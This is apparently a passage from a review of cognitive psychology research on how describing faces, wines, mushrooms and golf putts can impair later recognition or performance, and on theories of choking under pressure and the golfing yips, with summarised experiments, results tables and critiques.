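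These results led researchers to propose that describing a face changes how people look at faces in general. People have to describe a face feature by feature, and they may still be looking at faces that way when they reach the line-up. They would recognise the robber better by taking in each face as a whole. If this account is right, the harm should spread to faces that nobody described, fade once people do something else, and also follow other tasks that focus people on details. Macrae and Lewis tested the last prediction by showing people the robbery video and then, instead of asking for a description, showing them large letters made up of small ones. People who named the small letters were worse than a control group at picking out the robber, and people who named the large letters were better. Chin and Schooler acknowledge a weakness in the account, which is that hardly anyone had checked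 directly whether describing a face makes people focus on details.

A third possibility is that describing a face leaves the memory intact but makes people less willing to choose anyone from a line-up. Someone who has struggled for five minutes to describe a man may conclude that they don't remember him well. If so, they should also choose less often when the line-up does not include the robber, and the effect should disappear when everyone must pick a face. Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, found both. But in other studies, including the 1990 paper, describing the face impaired recognition even when people had to choose, so caution cannot explain every result.

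More than one of these explanations could be correct, since a person might misremember a nose, focus too much on noses and feel unsure about the whole face. The original experiment can't be used to distinguish between them, because it measured only how many people picked the right man from a lineup that always included him.

### How caution alone can lower the score

Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose that describing the robber has no effect at all on memory. Of every 100 people who see a line-up that includes him:

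- 40 are sure which man he is, and 20 more think they probably know, and all 60 are right;
- 5 are sure about a wrong man, and 15 more think a wrong man is probably the robber;
- 20 recognise nobody.

Of every 100 people who see a line-up without the robber, 10 are sure that someone in it is him, 30 think someone probably is, and 60 recognise nobody.

People who listed capitals choose a man if they think he is probably the robber, while people who described the robber choose only if they are sure. The table compares the describers with another invented group, whose memory really has suffered but who are no more cautious than the people who listed capitals.

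| Invented counts per 100 people | Robber present: chose him | Robber present: chose a wrong face | Robber absent: chose anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed capitals | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Described him, same memory, more cautious | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Described him, worse memory, no more cautious | 40 | 30 | 40 |

In both groups that described the robber, 40 people picked him, so a researcher who counted only correct choices would find the same 20-point deficit. The groups differed when the robber was not in the line-up. The cautious people accused an innocent man 10 times in 100, whereas the people with worse memories did so 40 times, as often as those who listed capitals. Cautious witnesses let more criminals go but accuse fewer innocent people, so a police force might not want to prevent the effect.

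In the replications, people who described the robber at once made slightly fewer correct choices and slightly fewer wrong ones than the others, which is what caution would produce. Describing him after a 20-minute wait lowered correct choices from 54% to 38% but left wrong ones at 25%. Caution alone should have reduced both. Most likely, describing the robber after a wait made people more cautious and also made their memory less useful, and the two effects on wrong choices cancelled out. Alogna and colleagues noted that either caution or a distorted memory might explain the pattern of errors, and called for studies that included line-ups without the robber.

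### What happens when the robber is missing

In these studies, discrimination means the ability to tell the guilty person from innocent people, regardless of how willing someone is to choose. Researchers can measure it by asking people how confident they are in their choices. They count the correct and mistaken choices made with high confidence, then add those made with medium confidence, and so on, and plot the running totals as a curve. If two groups differ only in caution, their curves are the same. In the invented example, the people who listed capitals made 40 correct and 10 mistaken choices that they were sure about, the same numbers as for the cautious group.

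Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, used this method with a short crime video. People who gave an ordinary description discriminated less well than people who gave none. Making people report everything they could made them more cautious but did not reduce discrimination further. People told to report only accurate information discriminated better than either group, which suggests some of the harm comes from guessing.

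Wilson and colleagues reused the original robbery video and showed about half of their participants a line-up without the robber. They also ran tests with a single photograph of either the robber or an innocent man. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the robber when he was present and the percentage who chose an innocent suspect when he was absent. For the line-ups, the second figure is an estimate, because any of six innocent men could have been the suspect.

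| | Chose the robber: described / did not | Chose an innocent suspect: described / did not | Discrimination after describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up, described at once | 52 / 49 | 9 / 11 | No clear difference |
| Line-up, described after 20 minutes | 38 / 62 | 7 / 9 | Worse |
| Single photo, described at once | 57 / 65 | 18 / 29 | No clear difference |
| Single photo, described after 20 minutes | 43 / 68 | 17 / 25 | Worse |

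People who had described the robber were more cautious in all four experiments, but they were worse at telling him from other people only when they had waited 20 minutes before describing him. One line-up experiment recruited mostly students and the other mostly online volunteers, so comparing them is not quite fair. But the two experiments with a single photograph both used students from the same university, and they showed the same pattern.

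Wilson and colleagues suggest that people forget the robber's distinctive features during the wait, so they write a vaguer description that fits several men in the line-up and rely on it when they choose. People who wrote at once did use more words that could distinguish him from the others. This would be a version of the original explanation, in which people use their words instead of their memory of the face. It also explains why strangers did so badly with the later descriptions. But strangers did little better than chance with the early ones, so those can't have been very informative either. And because people who waited before writing then went straight on to the line-up, a lingering habit of looking at features separately would explain the results just as well.

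Describing the robber made witnesses worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, but it did not make confident witnesses noticeably less reliable. In the line-up experiment with the 20-minute wait, witnesses who chose a suspect with high confidence were right 91% of the time if they had described the robber and 95% of the time if they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A court would learn more from how sure witnesses were at the line-up than from whether they had described the suspect beforehand.

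*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a recent review, still cites faces as a case in which describing something makes it harder to recognise, and notes that the size of the effect depends on timing. The experiments with lineups that left out the robber support the narrower claim that describing a face can make people worse at telling it from others, but that some of the well-known deficit comes from people being more reluctant to pick anyone. Such caution would be a less obvious explanation for harm to a physical skill, since a golfer who has just described a putt still has to hit the ball and has no equivalent of answering "not present".

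## Verbal overshadowing in wine tasting and golf

Hardly anyone has a good vocabulary for faces, so the face experiments can't show whether a good vocabulary would prevent the harm from describing them. Wine is more useful because some people who know it well have learned to describe it and others haven't.

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, proposed that describing something does most harm when a person's skill at perceiving it has outrun their vocabulary for it. In their view, a description makes people rely more on words and less on perception. This costs them little if they are equally good, or equally bad, at both. The hypothesis makes a different prediction for each level of skill:

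- Novices can neither tell wines apart well nor describe them well, so describing a wine should make little difference.
- Intermediates drink wine regularly but have little training. They can tell wines apart better than they can describe them, so describing a wine should make them worse at recognising it.
- Trained professionals can do both well, so describing a wine should again make little difference.

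The harm should therefore grow as people gain experience and shrink once they learn the vocabulary. If skill alone made people vulnerable, professionals would suffer most.

### Recognising a wine after describing it

Melcher and Schooler tested 107 adults. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month, and the 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month on average. Most of the 25 experts worked, or had worked, in the wine trade. On a wine quiz scored out of four, novices averaged 1.1, intermediates 1.9 and experts 3.8.

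Participants had a minute to taste a red wine from an opaque cup. For the next four minutes, about half wrote a description that would let someone else pick out the wine, while the others did a crossword. Everyone then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated each from 1 (certainly a different wine) to 7 (certainly the same one). Their score was their rating for the original minus their average rating for the other three. Someone who gave the original a 6 and the others 3, 2 and 1 would score 4.

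Intermediates who described the wine scored significantly lower than those who did the crossword. Describing it made almost no difference to the experts' scores. Novices did somewhat better after describing it, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Among people who did the crossword, those who drank red wine more often scored higher (a correlation of 0.40). Among those who described the wine, scores correlated more strongly with quiz results (0.39) than with how often they drank red wine, which fits the idea that describing a wine makes people rely on what they can put into words.

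As with the police line-ups, the lower scores may reflect caution rather than worse recognition. Someone who rates the correct wine 6 and each of the others 2 scores 4. If writing a description only made that person less sure, they might give ratings of 5 and 3 and score 2, while still picking the right wine. There were also too few experts to show that describing a wine does them no harm. Most of the intermediates were taking wine appreciation classes or belonged to wine societies, so they may have done badly because they were using terms they had only half learned.

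The effect disappeared when everyone repeated the task with a second wine. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people had learned to switch between words and taste. Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes later tried to replicate the effect with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers who were not experts. According to the British Psychological Society, their study suggests that describing wines may help people tell them apart.

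Wine experts' good memory for wine doesn't seem to come from a larger vocabulary. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* compared 24 experts with 24 novices. The experts remembered wines better and described smells more accurately, but their ability to name smells was unrelated to how well they remembered them. This result is compatible with the vocabulary-gap hypothesis, which requires only that vocabulary prevent harm, but it counts against Melcher and Schooler's further suggestion that experts' skills at tasting and describing may be interchangeable.

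### Training people to recognise mushrooms

Regular wine drinkers may differ from other people in many ways besides their experience of wine. In 2004 the same researchers tried to create the gap themselves, using students who knew little or nothing about mushrooms. One group spent about 40 minutes sorting mushrooms into categories by trial and error, over about 300 brief displays of photographs. This trained them to categorize mushrooms by sight without teaching them any terms. A second group watched a 35-minute lecture on the parts of a mushroom and their names. A third group had no training.

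Each student then saw a new mushroom for ten seconds and spent three minutes either describing it or listing American states and cities. Finally, they looked for a different photograph of the same species among six pictures.

In the first experiment, with 416 students, 27% of the sorters who described the mushroom recognised it, compared with 42% of those who did not describe it. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but it looks borderline with only about 70 people in each group. Describing the mushroom made no significant difference to how well untrained students recognised it. The lecture group also did slightly worse after describing it (37% against 47%), although the researchers had expected them to do better.

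In the second experiment, with 235 students, the researchers gave the sorters more practice and pressed the lecture group to take notes. Describing the mushroom impaired recognition again, but this time the effect was clear only among the better sorters. In the lecture group, 54% of those who described the mushroom recognised it, compared with about 33% of those who didn't describe it. Some of this apparent benefit may be luck, because students in the first experiment who heard the same lecture and wrote no description had scored 47%.

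It is also unclear why vocabulary would have helped. When other students tried to find the mushroom from the written descriptions alone, they succeeded about 30% of the time whether the writer had sorted photographs or heard the lecture. This suggests that the lecture did not make the descriptions more informative, though some readers may not have understood the technical terms. The lecture may have helped by teaching students to look at a mushroom in a way that is easy to put into words, so that describing it did not change how they looked at it.

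### Golfers who described their putting

These experiments all test recognition. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, asked whether describing a movement makes people worse at performing it. (This is Michael Anderson, who studies memory, and not the John Anderson whose theory explains how rules merge.)

They recruited 80 golfers and divided them by the scores they reported for nine holes. The 40 higher-skill golfers averaged 42.5 strokes and had played for almost nine years. The 40 lower-skill golfers averaged 54.6 strokes and had played for about six. Par for nine holes is usually about 36, so the higher-skill golfers were competent amateurs, or intermediates by the wine study's definition. The lower-skill golfers were not beginners, although Medical Xpress' *Putting off the perfect putt?* (2009) calls them novices.

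Each golfer practised a putt of 1.83 metres until three in a row were on target. Half of each group then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of how they had putted, however insignificant it seemed. The other half rated how pleasant they found words unrelated to golf. Everyone then putted again until another three in a row were on target.

Higher-skill golfers who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had rated words, and did no better than the lower-skill golfers. Describing the putt did not hurt the lower-skill golfers' putting and may have helped it slightly. How much the golfers wrote and what kind of detail they included did not seem to explain the difference between the groups.

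"Twice as many putts" sounds as if the golfers lost half their skill, but needing three in a row magnifies a change in accuracy. If each putt has the same chance *p* of being on target, the average number of putts needed is:

1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³

If a golfer went from being on target 70% of the time to 52%, the average number of putts needed would double, from about 6.4 to about 12.7. That is still a large drop in accuracy for five minutes of writing. But the golfer has to start again after a single miss, so luck strongly affects this measure, and each of the four groups had only 20 golfers.

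No direct replication with skilled golfers seems to have been published, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* compares novices, intermediates and experts. Participants watched a fencing sequence four times, then either described it or looked for hidden words. As the title indicates, the effect of describing the sequence depended on expertise. But participants only had to recognise the sequence among new ones, so the experiment does not show whether describing a movement makes a fencer worse at performing it.

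### How a description could affect later putts

A golfer who attends to her wrists during a putt may disturb that stroke. Flegal and Anderson's golfers had stopped putting before they began to write, so some effect of the description must have carried over to their later putts.

One possible explanation is that declarative and procedural memory compete. Research by Russell Poldrack and colleagues suggests that activity in one system can suppress the other. In animals, damage to the medial temporal lobe, which is important for declarative memory, can improve procedural learning. In humans, activity there falls after practice at a skill-learning task. Five minutes of intense recall might therefore temporarily disrupt the system that controls the putt.

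If this is right, Flegal and Anderson expect a description to impair other skills learned in the same session, even ones the golfer never described. The subject of the description should also matter little, so recalling a holiday in detail should impair putting about as much as recalling a putt. Their experiment cannot test this because the comparison group rated words, which requires far less recall than describing a putt. A comparison group that spent five minutes writing about a holiday would show whether recalling anything in detail impairs putting or only recalling the putting itself does.

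The other possibility is that golfers keep paying attention to what they have just described. Someone who has written a paragraph about her wrists may keep noticing them when she putts again. The description might also break the merged routine back into separate steps. Flegal and Anderson think describing the movement in words may be essential to the impairment, because picturing a face without describing it does not impair recognition.

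Researchers could separate the effects of lingering attention from those of competition between memory systems by having golfers listen for a target word, as in Beilock's experiments, while putting again. The golfers would have less attention left for their wrists, which should reduce harm from lingering attention. There is no obvious reason why it should reduce harm from competition between memory systems.

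Both explanations have difficulty with a result from *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, in which golfers gave Level 3 reports while putting, explaining their thoughts as well as thinking aloud. Contrary to the study's prediction, this did not harm the more skilled golfers' performance. If explaining a putt while making it does no harm, it is surprising that describing it beforehand does so much. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Flegal and Anderson demanded every detail of the performance, whereas golfers who explain their thoughts may talk mainly about distance and line.

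### Beginners who described a new movement

Coaches often ask beginners to describe a new movement, and the vocabulary-gap hypothesis gives no reason to expect this to do harm. Researchers in Paris tested this with 80 adults who had never played golf. Half practised short putts and missed few of them. The others started farther from the hole and missed about half their putts, which tends to make learners try out rules about how to putt. After 160 putts, some people in each group spent three minutes describing what they had attended to, while the rest did a word search. Everyone then took 40 putts from a new distance, which was harder than the last practice distance for the first group and easier for the second.

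The table gives the average number of successful putts out of 40.

| Practice | Task afterwards | Last practice distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few misses | Described putting | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Few misses | Word search | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| Many misses | Described putting | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| Many misses | Word search | 24.8 | 30.5 |

Among people who had missed often, those who described their putting improved significantly less than those who did the word search. Among people who had missed less often, the difference was not significant. If describing a skill mainly harmed procedural knowledge, the people who missed less often should have been affected more, because those who missed often relied more on rules they could state. The researchers suggest that describing the putt distorted those rules without affecting procedural knowledge.

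The evidence for that pattern is weak. When the researchers compared the two kinds of practice directly, the harm from describing did not differ significantly between them. The people with many misses who described their putting started slightly ahead of their comparison group and ended fewer than two putts behind.

Describing a new movement does sometimes help. *Efficacy of Verbally Describing One's Own Body Movement in Motor Skill Acquisition* compared people who described their movements in a ball-rotation task with people who read aloud. Those who described their movements improved more in rotations per minute. They also dropped the balls less often, but only the next day. A test straight after the description, like the one in Paris, would not detect a benefit that takes a day to appear.

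### Whether teaching a skill makes people worse at it

Flegal and Anderson subtitled their paper "Or why those who teach can't do." They suggest that instructors who repeatedly explain a skill may lose it faster unless they work to maintain it. Their experiment did not test this, since it did not compare teachers with other golfers or follow anyone beyond the second round of putting.

The vocabulary-gap hypothesis predicts instead that a coach who explains putting every day should become better at describing it, so describing it should harm the coach's own putting less. Michael Anderson himself suggests in the Medical Xpress article that professionals with long practice at talking about their skill might be less susceptible to verbal overshadowing. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with golf coaches and with equally good players who have never taught.

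## Why attention to the steps can disrupt a practised skill

Choking means performing worse under pressure than one's skill would predict, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt that would have won a tournament. One explanation is that pressure makes people attend to movements they normally make without thinking. Theories of choking concern attention during the performance, whether or not the performer puts anything into words, whereas Flegal and Anderson's golfers described their stroke after they had stopped putting.

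### How a routine could come apart

Suppose an experienced driver is taking a test to become an instructor. She badly wants to pass, so she becomes self-conscious and starts focusing on each step of changing gear. Normally, the goal of reaching third gear sets off the whole sequence. Now she presses the clutch, notices that it is down, moves the lever, notices that it is in third, and only then lets the clutch up.

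Beilock and colleagues describe a proposal by Richard Masters that attention breaks a single routine into smaller units, much like the ones a learner uses. The driver then has to start each unit separately, which slows her down and adds a chance of error at each transition. She might let the clutch up too soon, or pause for so long that the car loses speed.

This fits Anderson's view that a merged rule does not erase the knowledge it came from, because the driver could then still return to the separate steps. It also implies that beginners should not choke in this way, because they already carry out the steps one at a time. Paying closer attention to the steps might even help them.

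Three theories share this outline but differ about what the driver does with her attention:

- Self-focus, proposed by Roy Baumeister in 1984: pressure makes her self-conscious, and she turns her attention to how she is performing in order to get it right.
- Reinvestment, proposed by Masters: she uses stated rules to control a movement that had become automatic. She tells herself "clutch right down first" and obeys.
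- Explicit monitoring, the term Beilock and Carr prefer: she directs attention to the component steps while performing. They often mention monitoring and control together, but on this view simply watching what her left foot does may be enough to disrupt it.

Whether choking comes from reinvestment or from monitoring alone matters for training. If it comes from reinvestment, someone who learned a movement without rules should be protected, because people can only reinvest rules they know. Masters tested this idea in 1992. If monitoring alone is enough, that person could still choke, because monitoring a movement requires no rules. Experiments rarely separate the two explanations, since a driver who monitors her foot may also start correcting it.

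Masters and colleagues also proposed that some people are more prone to reinvestment than others. *Reinvestment* (Klämpfl, Lobinger and Raab, 2013) describes a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, the Movement-Specific Reinvestment Scale. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 6, with statements about conscious control, such as "I am always trying to think about my movements when I carry them out," and about self-consciousness, such as "I am self-conscious about the way I look when I am moving."

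The theory predicts that people with high scores will choke more often and benefit more from distraction. The score measures a general tendency, so it doesn't measure whether someone reinvested during a particular putt or gear change. A link between high scores and poor performance would also be hard to interpret, because people who often perform badly have good reason to think about their movements.

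### Practising in front of a camera

In the third experiment of their 2001 paper, Beilock and Carr compared practising while self-conscious with practising with a distraction. Self-conscious practice should protect people if they choke because they are not used to attending to their movements, while distracted practice should help instead if they choke because worry distracts them.

In one experiment, 54 students with little or no golf experience each practised 270 short putts, in three groups of 18. One group simply putted. Another listened to recorded words while putting and repeated the word "cognition" whenever they heard it. The third putted in front of a video camera, after hearing that golf teachers and coaches would study the recordings.

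The researchers then removed the camera and the recorded words, and everyone took 18 more putts without knowing they were a test. Before the final 18 putts, the researchers offered each student $5 for improving their accuracy by 20%, but only if a partner improved as well. They told each student that the partner had already improved, so if the student failed, neither would get the money.

Under this pressure, the students who had simply putted and those who had practised with the recorded words became significantly less accurate. Those who had practised in front of the camera became slightly more accurate, though the improvement was not quite significant.

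Another 54 students did the same three kinds of practice with alphabet arithmetic, in which they judged whether equations such as "A + 2 = C" were true by counting two letters on from A. Pressure made none of the groups worse, and all three became faster. This suggested that choking is a problem for complex movements that run outside working memory. But the task was a weak test of whether worry can disrupt mental work. Students saw only nine different equations and practised each one 30 times. Their average response time fell from more than three seconds to less than a second and a half, probably because they had memorised many of the answers.

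The fourth experiment tested 32 novices with the money and the partner after 27 practice putts, and again after another 225. Half of them practised in front of the camera and half with the recorded words playing.

Both groups putted better the first time they were put under pressure. Their accuracy dropped again in the practice putts that followed, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. The second time, those who had practised in front of the camera improved under pressure again, but those who had practised with the words got worse. As the theory predicts, pressure helped these people when they were beginners but harmed them a few hundred putts later.

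The experiment did not measure what people attended to. Practising in front of a camera may have made them less nervous by getting them used to being judged, whatever they thought about while putting. A few hundred short putts also do not make anyone an expert, so the results show only that choking can appear after a modest amount of practice.

An earlier study by Lewis and Linder (1997) also found that practising on camera protected people from choking at golf. Counting backwards from 100 while putting under pressure reduced the choking too. This would be expected if counting keeps people from attending to the stroke. If people choked because worry distracted them from their putting, a further distraction should have made the choking worse.

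### Watching one's own movements without pressure

A more direct test is to ask people to attend to a movement without putting them under pressure. Beilock and colleagues did this with 21 experienced golfers, who each took 20 ordinary putts, 20 while attending to their swing, and 20 while listening to tones. In the swing task, they had to say "stop" at the moment the club head finished moving, and in the tone task, they had to say "tone" whenever they heard a particular tone. Half of the golfers did the swing task first and half did the tone task first.

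Ordinary putts finished an average of 15.1 centimetres from the target. With the tones, the average was 13.7 centimetres, not significantly different from ordinary putts. When golfers attended to their swing, the average rose to 19.4 centimetres. They rarely missed a response in either task, so the difference does not seem to come from neglecting one of the tasks.

But the two tasks also differed in timing. Golfers had to say "stop" at the end of every stroke, whereas the target tone sounded only about once every eight seconds and would often have come while they were preparing to putt. Getting ready to speak at an exact moment might spoil a stroke even if attending to the club does not.

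A second experiment, with soccer players, largely avoids this problem because sounds prompted the players to speak at about the same rate in both tasks. Ten novices and ten players with an average of 13 years' experience, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around six cones as fast as they could, using only one foot. In the attention task, when they heard a tone, they had to say whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or outside of the foot. In the distraction task, they listened to words and repeated "thorn" whenever they heard it. The table gives the average time in seconds.

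| Players and foot | Ordinary dribbling | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |

Experienced players took about a second and a half longer to dribble with their right foot when they attended to it, but attending to their left foot made them faster with that foot. While attending, they dribbled faster with their weaker left foot than with their stronger right foot.

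This is good evidence that the harm depends on how practised the movement is. If saying which side of the foot touched the ball slowed players only because it is harder than repeating a word, it should have slowed the left foot too. Experienced players also don't seem to be simply bad at attending to their feet. The main weakness is that the experiment was small, with each player's time averaged over only two runs in each condition.

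The novices' improvement is less certain. Everyone did the ordinary dribbling first, so novices may have been faster later because they had warmed up. Warming up does not explain why they also dribbled faster when attending to the foot than when listening for a word, but that could be either because attending to the foot helped or because the words distracted them. Beilock and colleagues note that other researchers, including Gabriele Wulf, have found that beginners learn less well when attending to their movements than when attending to the effects of those movements.

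In 2004, Rob Gray studied both attention and pressure in experiments with expert baseball players. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) report in *Choking Under Pressure* that Gray had the players bat in a simulator and say whether the bat was moving up or down whenever a tone sounded, which happened at unpredictable moments. Monitoring the bat this way made them bat worse.

Gray then put players under pressure. They made more batting errors and their movements became more variable, but they became better at judging which way the bat was moving. This suggests that expert batters were attending more to the swing under pressure. The camera experiments relied on the assumption that pressure changes where people direct their attention, without testing it.

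Pressure could still have made players more aware of the bat and, separately, made them hit worse, for instance by tensing their muscles. The finding that monitoring by itself disrupts batting makes this less likely.

Putting accuracy and dribbling time measure only the outcome, so none of these results shows directly that a routine broke into separate units. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers could record the movement in detail and look for new pauses between its parts, at the points where beginners pause.

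### When worry is the problem

According to distraction theory, pressure does almost the opposite and takes attention away from the task. Someone thinking "I must not fail" has less working memory left for the task. The theory comes from research on anxiety in exams, where a student may have to hold several intermediate results in mind at once.

Tohill and Holyoak (2000) showed people pairs of pictures and asked which object in one matched an object in the other. For example, a woman might be holding a dog in the first picture and a baby in the second. To match the dog with the baby, people have to keep in mind who is holding what. Highly anxious people were less likely to make such matches, even when the researchers told them to.

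Beilock therefore looked for a task that needs more working memory than alphabet arithmetic, and chose modular arithmetic. People judge whether a statement such as this one is true:

51 ≡ 19 (mod 4)

The person subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 32, and then divides by 4. The result is 8, a whole number, so the statement is true. Statements like this one are difficult because the subtraction involves borrowing from the tens column. The person has to keep track of the borrowing and then remember the 32 for the division. A statement with single-digit numbers, such as 7 ≡ 2 (mod 5), is easier.

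Across four experiments, pressure made people worse at difficult statements that they had not practised, but not at easy ones. In the last experiment, people had already worked through some statements 50 times and others only once or twice. Pressure did not harm their performance on difficult statements they had practised heavily, presumably because they now remembered the answers instead of calculating them, as Logan's theory predicts.

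Practice therefore makes putting more vulnerable to pressure and sums less vulnerable. A practised putt is a sequence of movements that attention can interrupt. A remembered answer to a sum has no steps to interrupt, and there is little for worry to disrupt.

Distraction theory does not easily explain why beginners at golf putted better under pressure, since they rely on working memory and putt worse when they also have to listen for a word. Beilock suggests that even a beginner's putt does not require juggling information the way a difficult sum does. It is also possible that pressure distracts beginners a little but makes them concentrate enough to compensate.

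### Being watched and playing for money

DeCaro and colleagues propose that whether pressure distracts people or makes them attend to their movements depends partly on the kind of pressure, not only on whether the task is academic or athletic. People performing for a reward may worry about the result, which takes up working memory. Being watched may instead make them attend to how they are performing, because that is what the observers are watching.

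To test this, the researchers used two tasks with the same pictures. Each picture was a coloured square containing one or two symbols, and people learned by trial and error whether it belonged to category A or B. In the rule task, a single feature decided the category, such as whether the symbols were red or green. People find this kind of rule by testing one idea after another, which requires working memory.

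In the other task, three of the four features each counted for A or for B, and the majority determined the correct answer. Hardly anyone works this rule out in words, so people are thought to learn it gradually, by associating pictures with answers.

In the main experiment, 130 students learned one category of each type without pressure, then another of each type under one of three conditions. Some continued without pressure. Some could earn $10 if they improved by 20%, and were told the same story about a partner that Beilock and Carr had used. The others worked in front of a camera and an experimenter, and were told that students and professors would watch the recording.

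Playing for money slowed learning only in the rule task, and being watched slowed it only in the voting task. Students reported about the same pressure in both cases, so a difference in stress does not seem to explain the result.

The students' answers also suggest why being watched did harm. In the voting task, students on camera more often answered as if they were following a rule based on two or three features, and those who relied more on such rules took longer to learn. This looks like reinvestment, since they were using rules for something they did better without them. But they were still learning the task, so they had no merged routine for attention to break up.

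The researchers therefore tested a practised movement as well. Students pressed keys in response to squares on a screen, without being told that the squares often followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions. After more than 1,000 presses within the sequence, those under no pressure responded about 10% faster when the squares followed it than when they appeared at random. The advantage was the same for students playing for money, but only 5% for those on camera. The overall difference between the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so this result is less certain than the one with the pictures.

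The explanation also conflicts with Beilock and Carr's golf results. DeCaro and colleagues treat those experiments as combining both kinds of pressure. By Beilock and Carr's account, however, the pressured test added only the offer of money and the story about the partner, and they had switched the camera off. If such an offer only distracts people, it should not have harmed a practised putt. Perhaps the golfers felt that the partner would judge them, but DeCaro and colleagues' students heard the same story. Either the kind of pressure matters less than DeCaro and colleagues suggest, or a reward can make golfers attend to their movements but does not have this effect on people pressing keys.

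The two explanations lead to different advice. DeCaro and colleagues found that a distraction, watching for the letter S between pictures, protected people doing the voting task on camera. Asking people to think about each choice and rate their confidence seemed to help those doing the rule task for money. Only 37 people took part, and no group faced the pressure without an extra task, so these remedies need a larger test. Even so, it seems reasonable that concentrating on each step of a sum would help a worried student, and that a mild distraction would help a golfer who can't stop thinking about her wrists.

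### The yips

Golfers with the yips make involuntary movements when they putt, usually a jerk or twist of the wrist or lower arm just before the club meets the ball. The yips have ended or disrupted many professional careers, and at first they look like an extreme form of choking. Klämpfl and colleagues cite a cricketer who wondered, at the start of his run-up, how to let go of the ball, and then could not release it.

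*The yips* (Afrassiabian, Mahato and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys of golfers. In one, 28% of those who replied said they had the yips. In the other, of tournament players, 52% did. In each survey, more than half of the people contacted did not reply, and players with the yips may have been more willing to answer than others, or less willing. When Afrassiabian and colleagues tried to recruit golfers, some did not want to discuss the yips for fear of getting them.

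In *Perception of yips among professional Japanese golfers* (2021), 35% of the professionals who responded had experienced the yips, and about 57% of those blamed psychological causes. But Nisbett and Wilson's work shows that people can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. Many golfers will also have heard the psychological explanation from others.

Klämpfl and colleagues tested whether reinvestment causes the yips. They filmed golfers making one-handed putts from a metre away and selected 19 who showed the involuntary movements. A tone sounded during each putt. For 20 putts, the golfers attended to their putting arm and afterwards marked on a drawing where it had been when the tone sounded. For the other 20, they attended to the tone and afterwards said whether it was high or low.

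Klämpfl and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions in the number of putts holed or in how much the putter's rotation speed at impact varied. If conscious control causes the yips, listening to the tone should have reduced them. Scores on the reinvestment scale also did not predict how well the golfers putted, how erratic their movements were, or who would benefit from distraction.

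The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers chose the number of golfers to detect an effect as large as the one attention had produced in healthy golfers. They later estimated that they had only a 7.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. The result is therefore evidence against attention being a major cause of the yips, but attention may still play some part. There was also some carry-over between the two conditions, which could have hidden a difference.

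Reinvestment theory predicts harm only to a movement that has become automatic, and most of the golfers were unfamiliar with putting one-handed. Klämpfl and colleagues reply that if the golfers were effectively beginners at the task, attending to the arm should have helped them, and it did not. This is a fair point, although the evidence that attention helps beginners is uncertain.

The yips also occur in practice sessions, where little is at stake. This does not rule out reinvestment as a cause, since a golfer who expects her wrist to jerk may try to control it even when nobody is watching. But her attempt at control could then be a response to the yips rather than their cause.

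Another explanation for the yips is dystonia, a neurological disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions, sometimes only during one particular task. The review *Sports-Related Dystonia* (2021) describes a study in which five of ten golfers with the yips simultaneously tensed the muscles that bend the wrist and those that straighten it. Some researchers therefore distinguish yips caused by dystonia from yips caused by choking. If both kinds exist, an experiment that mixes them could miss an effect of attention that occurs in only some of the golfers.

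The yips could also be a learned reaction to hitting the ball. Marquardt (2009) found that they disappeared when golfers swung the putter without a ball. Removing the ball also removes any chance of missing, so anxiety could equally explain this result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having golfers hit a ball with no hole or target. If the yips came back, contact with the ball would be a more likely trigger than fear of missing.

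## Whether attention to technique always harms experts

Coaches often tell experienced players to stop thinking about their technique and trust it. The argument behind this advice has three premises:

1. An expert's movements are automatic.
2. Attending to an automatic movement disrupts it.
3. A disrupted movement produces a worse result.

The conclusion is that experts should not think about their technique while they perform.

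Gray (2011), who also ran the batting experiments, gives the usual reason for the second premise. Attention is thought to shift a movement from efficient automatic programs to slow, error-prone conscious control. Wulf (2007) stated the conclusion strongly, writing that when experienced people attend to the details of a skill, "the result is almost certainly a decrement in performance."

The philosopher Barbara Montero quotes that remark to dispute it. In her book *Thought in Action* (2016), which she summarises in the blog post *Choking Under Pressure* (2016), she argues that experts often perform at their best while consciously thinking about what they are doing. If she is right about even some experts, attention does not always do harm, though the coaches' advice could still be sound for most players most of the time.

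### How much of an expert's performance is automatic

The first premise has good support for simple, repeated movements. Experienced golfers can putt while listening for a word, and they remember little of an ordinary putt. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain object in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking* that such tasks are too easy to show how experts manage harder ones. Beilock and Carr's golf team repeated a single putt, and Gray's batters swung at several hundred virtual pitches of only two kinds, fast and slow. If thinking helps mainly when conditions change, it was of little use in these experiments, and a distraction could prevent it without harming performance.

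Listening for a tone is also a poor experimental substitute for worry. A golfer can reorganise her attention to fit in a dull second task, but worry about an embarrassing failure may keep distracting her. So the finding that experts cope with tones does not show that they could cope with every distraction.

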